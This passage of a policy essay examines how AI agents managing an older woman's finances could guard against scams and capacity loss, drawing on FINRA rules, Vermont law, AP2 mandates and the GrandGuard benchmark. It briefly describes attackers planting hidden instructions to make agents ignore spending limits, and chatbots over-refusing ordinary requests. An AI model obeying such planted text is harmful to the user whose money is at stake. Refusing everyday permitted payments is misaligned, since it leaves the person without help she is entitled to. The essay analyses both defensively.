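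The firm must start an internal review at once. Within two business days it must notify the customer's trusted contact and everyone authorized to act on the account, except anyone it suspects. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and 30 more if it has reported the matter to a state agency or a court, for a maximum of 55.

FINRA added the last 30 days after a review in which firms said that 25 days were often too few for the authorities to act. The review was an evaluation by the rule's users and did not measure how much money the holds save or how often they delay legitimate payments. The rule permits holds but does not require them, so a firm that fears angering a customer can release the money. It also does not cover ordinary bank accounts.

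State laws partly fill that gap. In Texas, a bank that suspects someone is exploiting a customer who is disabled or at least 65 must report it to the state and may hold the transaction. The hold expires ten business days after the report, unless an agency asks for up to 30 more. Other states set different periods, and some don't let banks hold transactions. Since October 2024, payment firms in the United Kingdom have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This may give them time to make a phone call but probably not to investigate.

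The best numbers on the value of speed come from a related measure, freezing money after a scam is reported. In 2024 an FBI team asked banks to freeze money in 2,651 incidents, and the banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million reported lost, or 72%, according to the FTC. In one case, an older person wired $49,500 after an on-screen warning gave a false number for Microsoft. The victim reported it quickly, and the receiving bank froze the whole sum. These cases were all reported in time, so the success rate for all scams must be far lower. People with dementia, who may not realize for weeks that anything is wrong, stand to gain the most from a hold that does not depend on them to report the scam.

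All holds are less effective when the customer insists on paying. Ruth may tell the broker that she loves Dennis and wants him to have the money. A hold gives other people time to talk to her, but if she has capacity and still wants to pay when it ends, the broker will usually have to send the money.

### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone the principal names in advance to be told about concerns. This person has no power over her affairs. Under FINRA's Rule 4512, a brokerage firm must make reasonable efforts to get the name of one adult contact for each individual customer's account. The firm may then talk to that person about possible exploitation, the customer's health, or who holds a power of attorney. The contact cannot look at the account at will, trade in it, or stop a payment.

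A contact has so little power that Ruth could name a friend she would never trust with her money. But she can decline to name anyone, and the firm may open the account anyway. If she does name someone, the firm may decide not to call them. The person she chooses at 72 could be dead or estranged by the time she is 80, and some people will name the relative who later exploits them. If Ruth's daughter is her representative, Ruth would be safer naming someone else as her contact, so that the firm still has someone to call if it suspects the daughter.

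#### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI has introduced a feature with the same name but a different purpose. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) describes an optional setting for adults who may be at risk of harming themselves. The setting does not cover scams, unusual spending or a decline in mental capacity. If Ruth told ChatGPT that she was sending Dennis her savings, or asked it the same question twenty times in a day, the feature would not alert anyone.

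The user names one adult as a contact, who must accept an invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch with them. Trained reviewers then look at the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in with the user. The message contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

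OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers more narrowly to suicide. According to the page, the feature is limited to personal accounts and is not an emergency service. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

A company could adapt much of this design to financial alerts. The user's advance choice, the warning to her, the human review and the limited message would all reduce the harm of a false alarm. But the user's freedom to remove the contact would be a weakness, because Dennis could tell Ruth to do it. Financial alerts would also be harder to review. A reviewer can often tell from a conversation that someone is talking about suicide, but a $3,000 payment to a new friend may be a loan, a gift or a theft.

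### How an AI agent changes the risk

An AI agent can examine every payment, including those no bank employee sees. It can compare a new payee with years of earlier payments, detect that a supposed emergency resembles a known scam, and refuse or slow the payment. It can do this even when a caller demands money within the hour. It could also protect a person with dementia by making them less dependent on other people. If the agent pays for their shopping, a carer does not need their card.

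An agent could even enforce limits that are now rarely enforced. If the company had entered the terms of the power of attorney, the agent could block the daughter's request for a gift that section 201 does not allow, instead of leaving her brother to discover the gift three years later.

Ruth's own $2,000 limit would protect her less than she might expect. She is 80, and the typical loss that people her age report to the FTC is below that limit, so the agent would pay that amount without asking her. It would ask her about a single payment large enough to ruin her, but she would approve it if she believed Dennis.

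The agent also removes the protection that bank staff provide, since they might notice that a customer seems nervous or has someone on the phone telling her what to do. FinCEN found that both scammers and dishonest relatives increasingly avoid dealing with these staff. When an agent sends the payment, no one at the bank sees Ruth. The bank receives an order from software that has paid her bills correctly for years, which may seem more trustworthy than an order from a confused woman of 80.

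Anyone who controls the agent's account gains far more than they would from a stolen card. They may be able to reach several accounts at once, read Ruth's messages, and change the settings meant to protect her. Most of the scam reports in FinCEN's data already involved a stranger taking over a customer's account. A relative who knows Ruth's password would need no technical skill.

Someone without access to the account may still be able to influence the agent by giving it false information. An agent that reads Ruth's mail and pays her bills has to decide which requests are genuine. It may do this better than she can at 78, but a deception that works on her agent may also work on the agent of every other customer who uses the same software. If someone notices the fault, the company can correct it for all of them at once.

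Ruth may then have trouble getting the money back. Federal rules limit an American customer's losses from unauthorized electronic payments if she reports them promptly. But if she gave someone access to her account, that person's payments generally count as authorized until she tells the bank otherwise. Courts have not settled how that rule applies when she gave access to software that someone else then deceived or took over. The bank could argue that she authorized the agent, and the agent's provider could argue that she was responsible for supervising it.

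## Instructions made in advance for the loss of capacity

Most safeguards against exploitation depend on someone noticing a problem after Ruth has become vulnerable. Ruth still has capacity at 72, so she can also tell her agent now what to do if she loses it. She should, because her instruction to "reinvest the rest" can go wrong even if nobody steals from her.

### "Reinvest the rest" after ten years

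Suppose the rest comes to $1,500 a month, rising with prices, and her shares return 4% a year after inflation. Over ten years Ruth pays in $180,000 and ends up with shares worth about $220,000 in today's money. Every purchase is below her $2,000 limit, so the agent never asks her about them.

At 82, Ruth needs paid care. Suppose it costs $4,000 a month. Her spare income covers $1,500, so she would have to sell $2,500 of shares each month, and at the same rate of return they would last nearly nine years. But the agent has invested every spare dollar, so her bank account can't cover the first invoice, and she left no instructions about selling.

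The investments have also become riskier for her, because she now has to sell some of them every month at 82, whereas at 72 she could have waited for the market to recover from a crash. If share prices fell by 30% just before her care began, and returns then went back to 4%, her money would last less than six years.

Ruth could have given the instruction an expiry date or stated its purpose. The table assumes that cash earns just enough interest to keep up with inflation.

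| Version | Savings at 82 | Part held in cash | When care begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | $220,000 | None | The agent has no instruction to sell |
| Expires at 77, and nobody renews it | $211,000 | $90,000 | Cash covers the shortfall for three years |
| "So that I can pay for care", with new money kept in cash from 78 | $214,000 | $72,000 | The agent stops saving and pays for care |

The expiry date costs Ruth only about $9,000, which is cheap for three years of care. But $90,000 in cash is the easiest money for Dennis to take. If renewal takes one tap, Ruth will probably renew the instruction at 77 without thinking, and she will be back to the version with no end date. An expiry date is also dangerous for bills, because her heating could go off when the instruction lapses.

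The purpose clause is better because it states what the savings are for. When Ruth's memory begins to fail at 78, care becomes more likely, and the agent has a reason to stop putting new money into shares. But somebody has to interpret the clause. "Care" might include a stairlift or a holiday with a nurse, and Dennis might call himself her carer. A human agent would probably take the clause as permission to sell shares, but a broker might want that permission in writing.

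Ruth can combine the two and add the missing permission: "Invest what is left after my bills so that I can pay for care. Ask me every January whether to continue. When I need paid care, stop investing and let my daughter sell enough to pay for it." Her daughter would also need a power of attorney.

### Who takes over and when

If Ruth gives her daughter access immediately, nobody has to decide later whether Ruth has lost capacity. But Ruth loses privacy, because her daughter can see her accounts for years before she needs to. Ruth can still keep control. The Vermont Department of Mental Health's *Advance Directives for Healthcare Q&A* compares a patient with capacity and her health-care agent to a pilot and co-pilot, and the patient's decision prevails if they disagree. Ruth's AI agent could apply the same rule to her and her daughter.

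If Ruth wants her daughter to wait before taking over, she has to choose a trigger. A doctor's letter is good evidence, but it may come late or never, which is also a problem with springing powers of attorney. Some online services use inactivity instead. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026) describes a Google tool that lets users choose someone to manage or delete their account after they die or stop using it for a long time. Inactivity would be a poor trigger for dementia, because Ruth may lose capacity and still message her agent forty times a day.

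Ruth could also choose an event that has nothing to do with capacity, such as her 80th birthday or a move into a care home. The Vermont Statutes Online's *Advance Directives for Health Care, Disposition of Remains, and Surrogate Decision Making* allows this for health care by letting a person name the condition that starts her agent's authority and specify how others will determine that it has happened. Anyone can check either of Ruth's events, but her daughter might take over while Ruth is still able to manage, or long after she stopped being able to. Any trigger will sometimes be wrong, so Ruth should also say how she can reverse the handover.

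She should separately name trusted contacts for the agent to tell about a concern, perhaps a friend as well as her daughter. To stop Dennis from having them removed, she could require two weeks' notice to a contact before any removal takes effect. The delay would be awkward if she had quarreled with the friend and wanted her removed immediately.

### Payments, limits and reviews

Ruth can sort her payments by comparing the harm of stopping them wrongly with the harm of continuing them wrongly. Payments for electricity, insurance and care should continue without an end date, up to a cap somewhat above the usual bill. Share purchases can stop as soon as there is serious doubt, because a few months in cash cost her very little. Payments to new people could wait for her daughter's approval, although this might delay paying a new plumber.

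Her charity gift is harder to classify. She could tell the agent to continue it as long as her savings exceed $50,000, which protects both the gift and her care. But she would set that figure without knowing what her care will cost, so someone must be able to change it.

Spending limits become outdated too. If prices rise by 3% a year, $2,000 in ten years will buy what about $1,490 buys now. Ordinary repairs will start to exceed the limit, and the agent will ask Ruth more questions just as she becomes less able to answer them. Raising the limit with inflation solves this, but it also raises the amount Dennis can get without the agent asking Ruth.

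A yearly review catches many of these problems. The agent could show Ruth each instruction, ask her what it is for, and keep her answers, which would later help her daughter work out what she wanted. Eventually Ruth will miss a review or be unable to explain her own instructions. She should decide at 72 what the agent does when that happens. A reasonable choice is for it to keep paying bills, stop buying shares, and tell her daughter.

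### Vermont's rule on treatment over objection

The weakness of all these settings is that Ruth can cancel them at 80 by telling the agent to ignore them. She might try to prevent this by instructing the agent in advance to disregard certain of her later objections. Such a self-binding instruction is often called a Ulysses clause, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens.

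Vermont allows self-binding instructions about health care. Normally, a Vermont patient can revoke an advance directive with or without capacity, and doctors generally may not treat her over her objection. The Vermont Statutes Online's *Authority and obligations of health care providers*, section 9707 of title 18, let her make an exception in advance if she meets these conditions:

- She names a health-care agent, who accepts the responsibility in writing.
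- Her clinician signs the provision and confirms that she appeared to understand the treatment's benefits, risks and alternatives.
- A lawyer, an ombudsman, a mental health patient representative or someone designated by the probate court explains the provision, and confirms that she appeared to understand it and to be free from pressure.
- The provision specifies the treatments, and states that she wants or refuses them even if she later objects.
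- She acknowledges that she is giving up her right to refuse or receive treatment while she lacks capacity, and that a clinician will judge her capacity.

When someone first signs such a provision, the clinician and whoever explains it to her must each meet her in person. The provision takes effect only after two clinicians find that she lacks capacity. Even then, no one may treat her unless her agent also authorizes the treatment.

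She can revoke the provision only while she has capacity. To protect her from a mistaken or outdated finding of incapacity, the statute lets her, her relatives and certain others ask for a new examination, which a clinician must then carry out. Vermont also has an emergency exception for a patient who lacks capacity and faces death or serious, irreversible injury if she does not get treatment within 24 hours.

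### The case for and against binding oneself

The main argument for self-binding is that it gives people more control over their lives. Someone who foresees that illness will distort her judgment may have no other way to protect what she cares about. Denying her instruction legal force also overrides a choice she made when she was well.

This argument is strongest for illnesses that come and go. Someone like the woman with bipolar disorder in *SAD v SED* has lived through earlier episodes and knows what she tends to do. She can also expect to recover, look back, and decide whether she was right to bind herself.

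Ruth is 72 and has never had dementia. If she develops it, she probably will not recover and be able to say she is glad that others ignored her while she had it. Her case therefore depends much more on the dispute between Dworkin, who gives priority to a person's earlier convictions, and Dresser, who gives priority to the patient who exists now.

There are two other objections to self-binding instructions. Circumstances change, so the person's later refusal may be right, even if she cannot explain it well. A patient who fights a drug may be reacting to a side effect that nobody knew about when she signed. The instructions also rely on other people to judge capacity correctly. If they wrongly decide that a patient lacks capacity, they use force on someone who was entitled to refuse.

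Vermont's safeguards address both objections fairly well. The health-care agent can decline to authorize a treatment that has become a bad idea, and two clinicians are less likely to make a mistake than one. The safeguards cannot address the objection that the frightened person in the room matters more than the document. Anyone who fully accepts that objection should reject the statute, however careful its procedure.

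### Self-binding instructions about money

Vermont's provision covers health care only, but Ruth might want something similar for her savings. Consider two instructions she could write at 72:

- "If I lose capacity, never send more than $500 to someone I met online, even if I insist."
- "If I lose capacity, keep giving $200 a month to my charity, even if I object."

There is a much stronger case for holding her to the rule about people she met online. The rule keeps money available for her later needs, and if it turns out to be a mistake, someone can still send the money next month. To enforce it, the agent only has to decline a payment, which is far less intrusive than giving a frightened patient an injection.

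The charity rule takes money from Ruth when she is asking to keep it, and she may be unable to get it back. Dworkin's argument gives the rule some support if the cause is central to her life, but the gift should at least pause until a person has considered her objection. In general, an instruction to hold money back can reasonably bind Ruth after she loses capacity, but an instruction to spend it should not by itself override her objection.

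Even the better rule should not bind her while she has capacity, because she is free to change her mind about people she meets online. So if she insists on paying at nine in the evening, somebody has to decide whether she has capacity, and two clinicians will not be available at that hour.

A delay avoids much of this difficulty. Ruth could specify that any request to weaken a protection takes effect after seven days, whether or not she has capacity. This restricts her very little, and nobody has to assess her capacity first. It would occasionally hold up an urgent and sensible payment, so she should exempt things like emergency medical bills.

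Someone must also be able to release Ruth from the stronger version. She should be able to do so if a qualified professional finds that she has capacity. Her daughter could do so as her representative, though for a large payment it would be safer to also require the agreement of a second person who does not stand to inherit. A court should always have the power. The company that runs the agent should not, because it may earn fees from the money it releases. Vermont likewise bars a patient's health-care provider from acting as her health-care agent.

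A rule like this restrains only the agent, so Ruth could still phone her bank and send Dennis the money herself. To protect herself from her own later decisions, she probably also needs a trust or an arrangement with the bank.

### What a delegation credential records

When Ruth's agent contacts her bank, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what she has allowed it to do. If she gives the agent her password, the bank cannot tell them apart. Authenticated delegation is meant to solve this by giving the agent its own credential.

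South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a version built on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read a person's flight bookings without her airline password. Ruth would first prove her identity to a service that vouches for its users, and register her agent there. She would then sign a delegation token, a digital record that contains:

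- links to her identity record and the agent's
- what the agent may do
- an expiry date, an address where others can check whether she has revoked the token, or both

The bank would check the signature, confirm both identities with the service, and compare the request with the permissions. If Ruth revoked the token, the bank could refuse the agent's next request without her having to change her password.

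The permissions must be precise for this to work. South and colleagues argue that limits written in plain language are too unreliable to use alone, because a model may misread them or an attacker may trick it into ignoring them. They suggest having a language model turn the user's words into exact rules for the user to check. Ruth's $2,000 limit is easy to convert, but "so that I can pay for care" is harder, because exact rules are better suited to listing accounts and websites than to describing a task's purpose.

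### Payment mandates in 2026

AP2, the payment standard that uses signed mandates, applies the same approach to purchases. Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent that will act while the user is away first drafts an "open" mandate, which sets limits instead of naming one purchase. Software with no language model then shows Ruth the limits and gets her consent. The open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so no other program can use it. For each purchase, the agent signs a "closed" mandate with the exact details, and the seller and the payment companies check it against her limits.

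This design would protect Ruth from many of her agent's mistakes. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can fully prevent hidden instructions from manipulating one. Even if Dennis fooled the agent, the payment companies should reject a payment outside Ruth's limits.

The available limits suit her charity gift. She could name the charity as the only payee, fix the amount at $200, allow one payment a month and no more than twelve in total, and set a budget of $2,400. The payments would then stop after a year unless she signed again.

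A purpose clause is much harder to include. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires whoever checks a mandate to treat any limit they do not recognize as failed. If Ruth's mandate contained a limit called "only for care", a seller whose software had no such rule would have to refuse the payment or ask her to approve it directly. Developers can define new limits, but each needs an exact method of checking. "Pay only these three care agencies" is easy to check, unlike "pay for care when Ruth needs it". The agent and her daughter will therefore have to follow her purpose themselves, while the mandate enforces a cruder version of it.

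The first version of AP2 supports card payments, and bank transfers are planned. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, are taking over the standard.

### When only Ruth can revoke

OAuth 2.0 lets an app keep its access while the user is absent, since people want their apps to work while they sleep. The bank's software cannot tell whether Ruth is asleep or no longer knows that she has an agent. It checks whether she has revoked the token and, since she has not, lets the agent continue.

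A payment mandate continues until it reaches one of its limits. If Ruth set an expiry date, all payments under the mandate stop on that date, including any for her heating. AP2 recommends an expiry date but does not require one, and its core specification describes no way to cancel a mandate early or pass it to a successor. A seller who has doubts can ask the user to confirm a purchase, but the user is Ruth, who may no longer be able to make that decision.

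Her bank can still block the card, and the AI company can suspend the agent, but either step may stop the electricity payment along with the share purchases.

Flanagan and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about accounts after death, found no widely adopted system that links delegated access to a user's incapacity, and no standard way to tell online services about that incapacity. Some password managers give a trusted person access in an emergency, but only if the user arranged it beforehand. The OpenID Foundation, which published the paper, is developing a specification for delegated authority that covers AI agents. An earlier white paper (OpenID Foundation, 2025) listed delegated authority among the long-term questions that such agents raise.

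Flanagan and colleagues propose a service that would give a person's chosen successors their own credentials once it had confirmed her death or incapacity, as her estate plan defines it. This works better for death, which happens once and affects every account, than for a loss of capacity, which may affect only some decisions. A notice that she was "incapacitated" could stop her from making decisions she is still able to make, so it should state which decisions it covers and when someone will reassess her capacity.

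Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that platforms should have to admit certified AI agents, and that the user must be able to end an agent's access. Once Ruth has lost capacity, her access controls may formally meet that condition while she is unable to use them. A certification scheme could fix this by requiring that a second person be able to stop each long-running agent.

Ruth could choose that person at 72. A friend might hold a credential that can pause share purchases and gifts but cannot spend money, see her messages or stop essential bills. Ruth would need to trust the friend much less than she would a representative, because the worst the friend could do is leave some money in cash for a while. Her daughter, acting under the power of attorney, could then revoke the old mandates and sign new ones in her own name.

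## How an AI agent should act when capacity is uncertain or lost

Few people will write detailed instructions for their own decline, and those who do will leave gaps. Suppose Ruth, who is 78, has repeated herself all week. Her agent has payments to make on Friday, and nobody qualified has assessed her capacity. The agent needs to act in a way that is acceptable whether or not she still has it.

### A procedure for doubtful cases

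The rules for human representatives and the safeguards against exploitation suggest six steps:

1. Keep essential payments going.
2. Explain the decision again, and ask about it in another form.
3. Delay anything Ruth could not reverse.
4. Tell the person she named in advance.
5. Accept orders from someone with proven authority.
6. If there is no such person, do only what preserves Ruth's position, and help to find a lawful decision-maker.

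These steps are a proposal by analogy, not a summary of any statute.

Essential payments come first because stopping them would hurt Ruth whether or not she has capacity. She has not asked the agent to stop paying for her heating, for example, and even if she lacks capacity, she still needs the heating and owes the money. Essentials include housing, utilities, food, medicine, insurance, taxes and the care she already receives, with payments capped a little above the usual bill. If a message asks the agent to send the electricity payment to a different bank account, the agent should treat that account as a new payee, since scammers use such messages to redirect money.

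Explaining again takes little effort. The agent can lay out the options as in the roof example, and it should also ask the question the opposite way. If Ruth says yes to both "Shall I send the money?" and "Shall I keep the money in your account?", she has not yet made a decision. Two attempts on different days are probably enough for most payments.

A delay gives the person time to consider the explanation and gives other people time to act. It should cover large payments to new recipients, sales of property, the cancellation of insurance, and changes to who controls the agent, but not everyday purchases such as groceries.

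The agent should tell the friend Ruth named as her trusted contact, because the friend can visit her, see that her fridge is empty, and ask about Dennis over lunch, none of which the agent can do.

If Ruth's daughter proves that she holds a power of attorney that is already in effect, the agent can follow her instructions without first settling whether Ruth has capacity. But if Ruth tells the agent to buy shares and her daughter tells it not to, the agent should leave the money in the account while they talk, because Ruth can still buy shares next month. If they still disagree and nobody has found that Ruth lacks capacity, the agent should follow Ruth's order, because the law presumes that she can decide.

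Without a representative, the agent should pay the bills, keep the insurance in force, leave new income in the bank, and make no new investments, gifts or loans. This is safe for a month, but it would serve the person poorly over a year because the agent could not hire a carer or sell shares to pay for one. The company behind the agent should therefore try early to have a decision-maker appointed. Ruth may still be able to sign a power of attorney at a time when she is thinking clearly, and the agent can offer to find her a lawyer and a doctor. If she no longer can, a relative can petition for guardianship. If she has no relatives, or her relatives are the source of the concern, the company can report it to adult protective services.

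### When a delay is worth its cost

An agent can use a simple rule to decide which payments to delay. Let *p* be the chance that Ruth lacks the capacity to make the decision, *H* the expected loss from obeying her if she lacks it, and *D* the loss from the delay if she has it.

If the agent obeys at once, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it delays, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Delaying is better when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as:

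*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose Ruth orders a $40,000 transfer to a new payee. She would lose all the money if she lacks capacity, and a delay would cost her $500 if she has capacity. The threshold is 500 / 40,500, or 1.2%. Now suppose she orders a $100 concert ticket, and missing the concert would be as bad for her as losing $50. The threshold is then 50 / 150, or 33%.

With a threshold of 1.2%, the agent should delay the transfer whether or not the detector flags the principal. In the earlier illustration, 8% of principals lacked capacity for some decision, as did 1.9% of those the detector had not flagged, and both figures are above the threshold. The agent can therefore drop the detector and apply one waiting period to every principal who sends a large sum to someone new.

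A waiting period for everyone also avoids singling out older people or giving Ruth the impression that an AI agent has questioned her capacity. Dennis cannot defeat it by coaching her to sound lucid. It also protects people who have capacity but have believed a lie, a benefit that the formula does not count.

But the result depends heavily on *H*, and $40,000 is the worst case. A person who lacks capacity may still send money to an honest builder. If only one in ten transfers by people who lack capacity did harm, *H* would be $4,000 and the threshold would rise to 11%, above the 8% of principals who lack capacity in the illustration. A waiting period for everyone would then cost more than it saved. The company could lower the threshold again by making the delay cheaper, for example by letting people schedule a house purchase a week ahead.

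| Order | Loss if she lacks capacity (*H*) | Cost of delay if she has it (*D*) | Delay when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 to a new payee, all of it lost | $40,000 | $500 | 1.2% |
| The same, but one transfer in ten does harm | $4,000 | $500 | 11% |
| The same, with a cheaper delay | $4,000 | $50 | 1.2% |
| $100 concert ticket | $100 | $50 | 33% |

*H* should also count only the loss that the delay is likely to prevent. If nobody talks to Ruth during the seven days, she may approve the transfer on the eighth. A waiting period without an explanation or a phone call from a friend prevents much less loss than the formula predicts.

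The formula omits dignity. Being made to wait for one's own money is humiliating, and a person may reasonably mind that more than the late fee. Someone could add a sum for it to *D*, but that sum would be a guess.

The rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one. In the earlier illustration, a detector's flag raised the chance of incapacity to 41%, so under the rule the agent would delay Ruth's concert ticket. If she ordered a ticket every week and the agent delayed each one, she would never hear a concert. By the formula's figures, 52 delays would cost her $2,600, and she would in effect have lost control of her spending money. The agent should therefore never delay spending within a set weekly sum, and it should limit how often it postpones the same request, because a delay that it keeps renewing is a refusal.

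### What changes when capacity is lost

The agent should treat Ruth as having lost capacity only when a qualified professional or a court has found that she lacks capacity for a particular decision, or when an event she chose in advance has occurred. The agent's own doubt is not enough. The company should check the evidence, record which decisions it covers, and set a date to review whether it still applies.

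While Ruth's capacity is uncertain, the delay is temporary, and she can still have her decision carried out by showing that she understands it. Once she has lost capacity for that decision, further explanation may help her take part, but her approval is no longer enough to authorize it.

| | Capacity uncertain | Capacity lost for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Regular essential bills | The agent pays them | The agent pays them until someone with authority takes over |
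| Buying more shares | The agent pauses if Ruth cannot confirm the instruction | The agent stops, and her representative decides |
| A small treat she can afford | The agent buys it | The agent buys it from an allowance set by her representative |
| A large payment to a new person | The agent delays it, then pays if she understands it | The agent does not pay, and passes her wish to her representative |
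| An order to stop a gift | The agent obeys | The agent stops the gift, and her representative can restart it |
| An order from her daughter under a power of attorney | The agent follows it unless Ruth objects | The agent follows it within the daughter's authority |

Ruth's wishes still matter for the items in the right-hand column. If she asks every week to visit the garden center, her daughter needs to know, so the agent should pass on the request in Ruth's words.

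An AI agent has a weaker legal basis for paying essential bills after a person loses capacity. If the loss is permanent, the person's earlier instructions have probably lapsed, so the company running the agent would be spending their money on uncertain authority, even though no sensible court would want their heating cut off. A statute could fix this by letting an agent pay a person's established bills for, say, 90 days while someone arranges a representative.

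### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five central values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people a decision affects.

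The most relevant passage of OpenAI's Model Spec quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) concerns choices that a user may regret. The model may consider how the user would respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think again, and it may raise these points. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to warn people and then let them make their own mistakes.

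This supports the second and third steps of the procedure, explaining again and delaying. It also counts against letting an agent decide for Ruth by predicting what she would have wanted. But it works best for someone who can reflect when prompted. If Ruth cannot weigh the loan to Dennis today or next week, more time will not produce a decision, and the agent needs a person with authority to make it.

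Mowshowitz reports that users can now explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. A programmer might sensibly do this to save time, but the change could also weaken protection. Dennis could have Ruth override the principle so that the agent no longer mentions how a payment would affect her savings.

The AI company Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview" and to consider the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. An agent can't protect Ruth by refusing everything, because a payment it refuses may be the one for her carer.

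Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but Askell and colleagues say rules work better in some cases, including when mistakes would be very harmful and when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. A large transfer to a new payee meets both conditions. If Ruth's agent decided each time whether to wait, Dennis would have a reason to keep trying to persuade it not to. If the payment software enforces a waiting period instead, he can't shorten it by persuading the agent.

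Both companies describe goals their models do not always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. A family therefore cannot rely on either document to predict what an agent will do with Ruth's money.

### GrandGuard

*GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to messages that are riskier for older people than for younger ones. For example, instructions for repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark could lead to a serious fall. The paper lists 50 risks to older people's money, health, privacy and emotional well-being, drawn from 25 reports of harm involving AI, 1,000 posts from an online forum about elder care, and six earlier studies.

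Three researchers then wrote 500 example messages, and a language model generated 10,000 more. After filtering, the team kept 3,249 risky messages and made a safe version of each. They sent 500 of the risky ones to ten models. A reply counted as safe only if it named the danger and did not help the user into it. Two AI models graded the replies, and the researchers settled cases where the two disagreed.

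Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied safely to 89.8% of the messages, GPT-5.1 to 56.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 45.0% and GPT-4.1 mini to 22.6%. All ten models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of which current model is safest.

The more lasting result may be that a chatbot can recognize a risk and still fail to act on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 95.2% of the messages as unsafe when asked only to classify them, yet more than half of its replies to them failed the test. Fan and colleagues then had a separate safety model read each message first and add private guidance for the chatbot. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 56.2% to 91.7%. An agent for Ruth could likewise have a separate check on each payment, so that it does not have to notice the danger and do the task in the same reply.

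The scores for replies cover only risky messages, so a chatbot that answered every message with a warning and a refusal would have scored 100%, even though Ruth could not have used it to pay for a haircut. Fan and colleagues also checked how often their safety model flagged safe messages. With their written policy, it flagged 86.0% of the risky messages, and 95.2% of its flags were correct. But half the messages in that test were risky. If one in twenty were risky in ordinary use, about half of its flags would be wrong with the same error rates.

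The policy is also too broad for an agent like Ruth's. Once a message describes someone as having dementia or confusion, the policy marks any request to make a financial, medical or legal decision as unsafe unless it only seeks information. This treats canceling a magazine the same as lending Dennis $40,000, contrary to the rule that capacity depends on the decision. The policy is defensible as a reason for a chatbot to take more care, but applying it to an agent that controls someone's money would amount to a full guardianship without a hearing.

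Fan and colleagues want models to avoid testing people's memory or confronting them with reality, and that part of the policy does suit the procedure. Ruth's agent can ask what she expects the new payment to do without asking whether she remembers last month's.

GrandGuard tests single replies by chatbots, not payments by agents over several years. A closer test would give agents a simulated bank account and a series of principals, some with capacity and some without, all writing equally muddled messages. It would count both the money lost to bad payments and the good payments the agent blocked. It should also include a dishonest relative, a false claim of guardianship, and a principal who asks the agent to stop.

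### Three episodes with Ruth

#### A larger gift to her charity

Ruth writes, "Make the charity $600 a month." She has given $200 a month for years, and her spare income covers the increase. The agent explains that the extra $400 will leave her account every month and asks why she wants to give more. "They've had floods," she says. "They need it now." When the agent asks how long the larger gift should last, she says she has already told it to send the money just once.

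She understands giving $400 once but not giving it every month. The agent should therefore send the $400, leave the regular gift at $200, and ask again next month. This carries out the part of her order that she understands and does little harm if the agent has misjudged her.

The expected loss is also well below $400, because even if Ruth lacks capacity for this decision, she would probably have wanted to help a cause she has supported for so long. The agent doesn't need to tell anyone about one such gift. If a new appeal arrived every week and she gave each time, the total could threaten the money for her care, and the agent should treat the next increase as a large payment.

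If a professional had already found that she could not make decisions about gifts, the agent would continue the $200 gift for now and send her request to her daughter. The daughter could increase the gift only if the power of attorney allowed her to.

#### A loan to a new friend

Dennis now asks Ruth for $40,000 to open a restaurant, and she tells the agent to send it. The waiting period for new payees applies, as it would at any age. The agent tells her that it can send the money in seven days and that it will notify her friend, as she arranged at 72 for large payments.

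During the week, the agent asks how she would pay her carer if Dennis never repaid her. It can also tell her what it knows about the request, such as that she has never met Dennis and that the bank account is in someone else's name. It might suggest that a lawyer write a loan agreement, which an honest borrower would probably accept.

If Ruth cannot say what a loan is, or believes that Dennis is giving her money, the agent should not pay. If her daughter has authority, the daughter decides. If nobody has authority, the agent keeps the money where it is while the company looks for a lawful decision-maker.

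In the other, harder outcome, Ruth says on the eighth day, "I know I may never see it again. I'd sell my shares to pay the carer. I want him to have it." She understands the risk, so the agent has no grounds to stop her under any test of capacity. The company can still decline to send the money if it has strong evidence of fraud, as long as it applies the same standard to every customer and tells her why. The refusal is then based on evidence about Dennis instead of a judgment about Ruth's mind, and she can still go to her bank, which may place its own hold. If the evidence shows only that the loan is foolish, the agent should send the money.

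Dennis may try to avoid the waiting period by asking for smaller payments. Twenty-seven payments of $1,500, each below Ruth's $2,000 limit, come to $40,500. The company should therefore add up everything she sends to a new person over several months.

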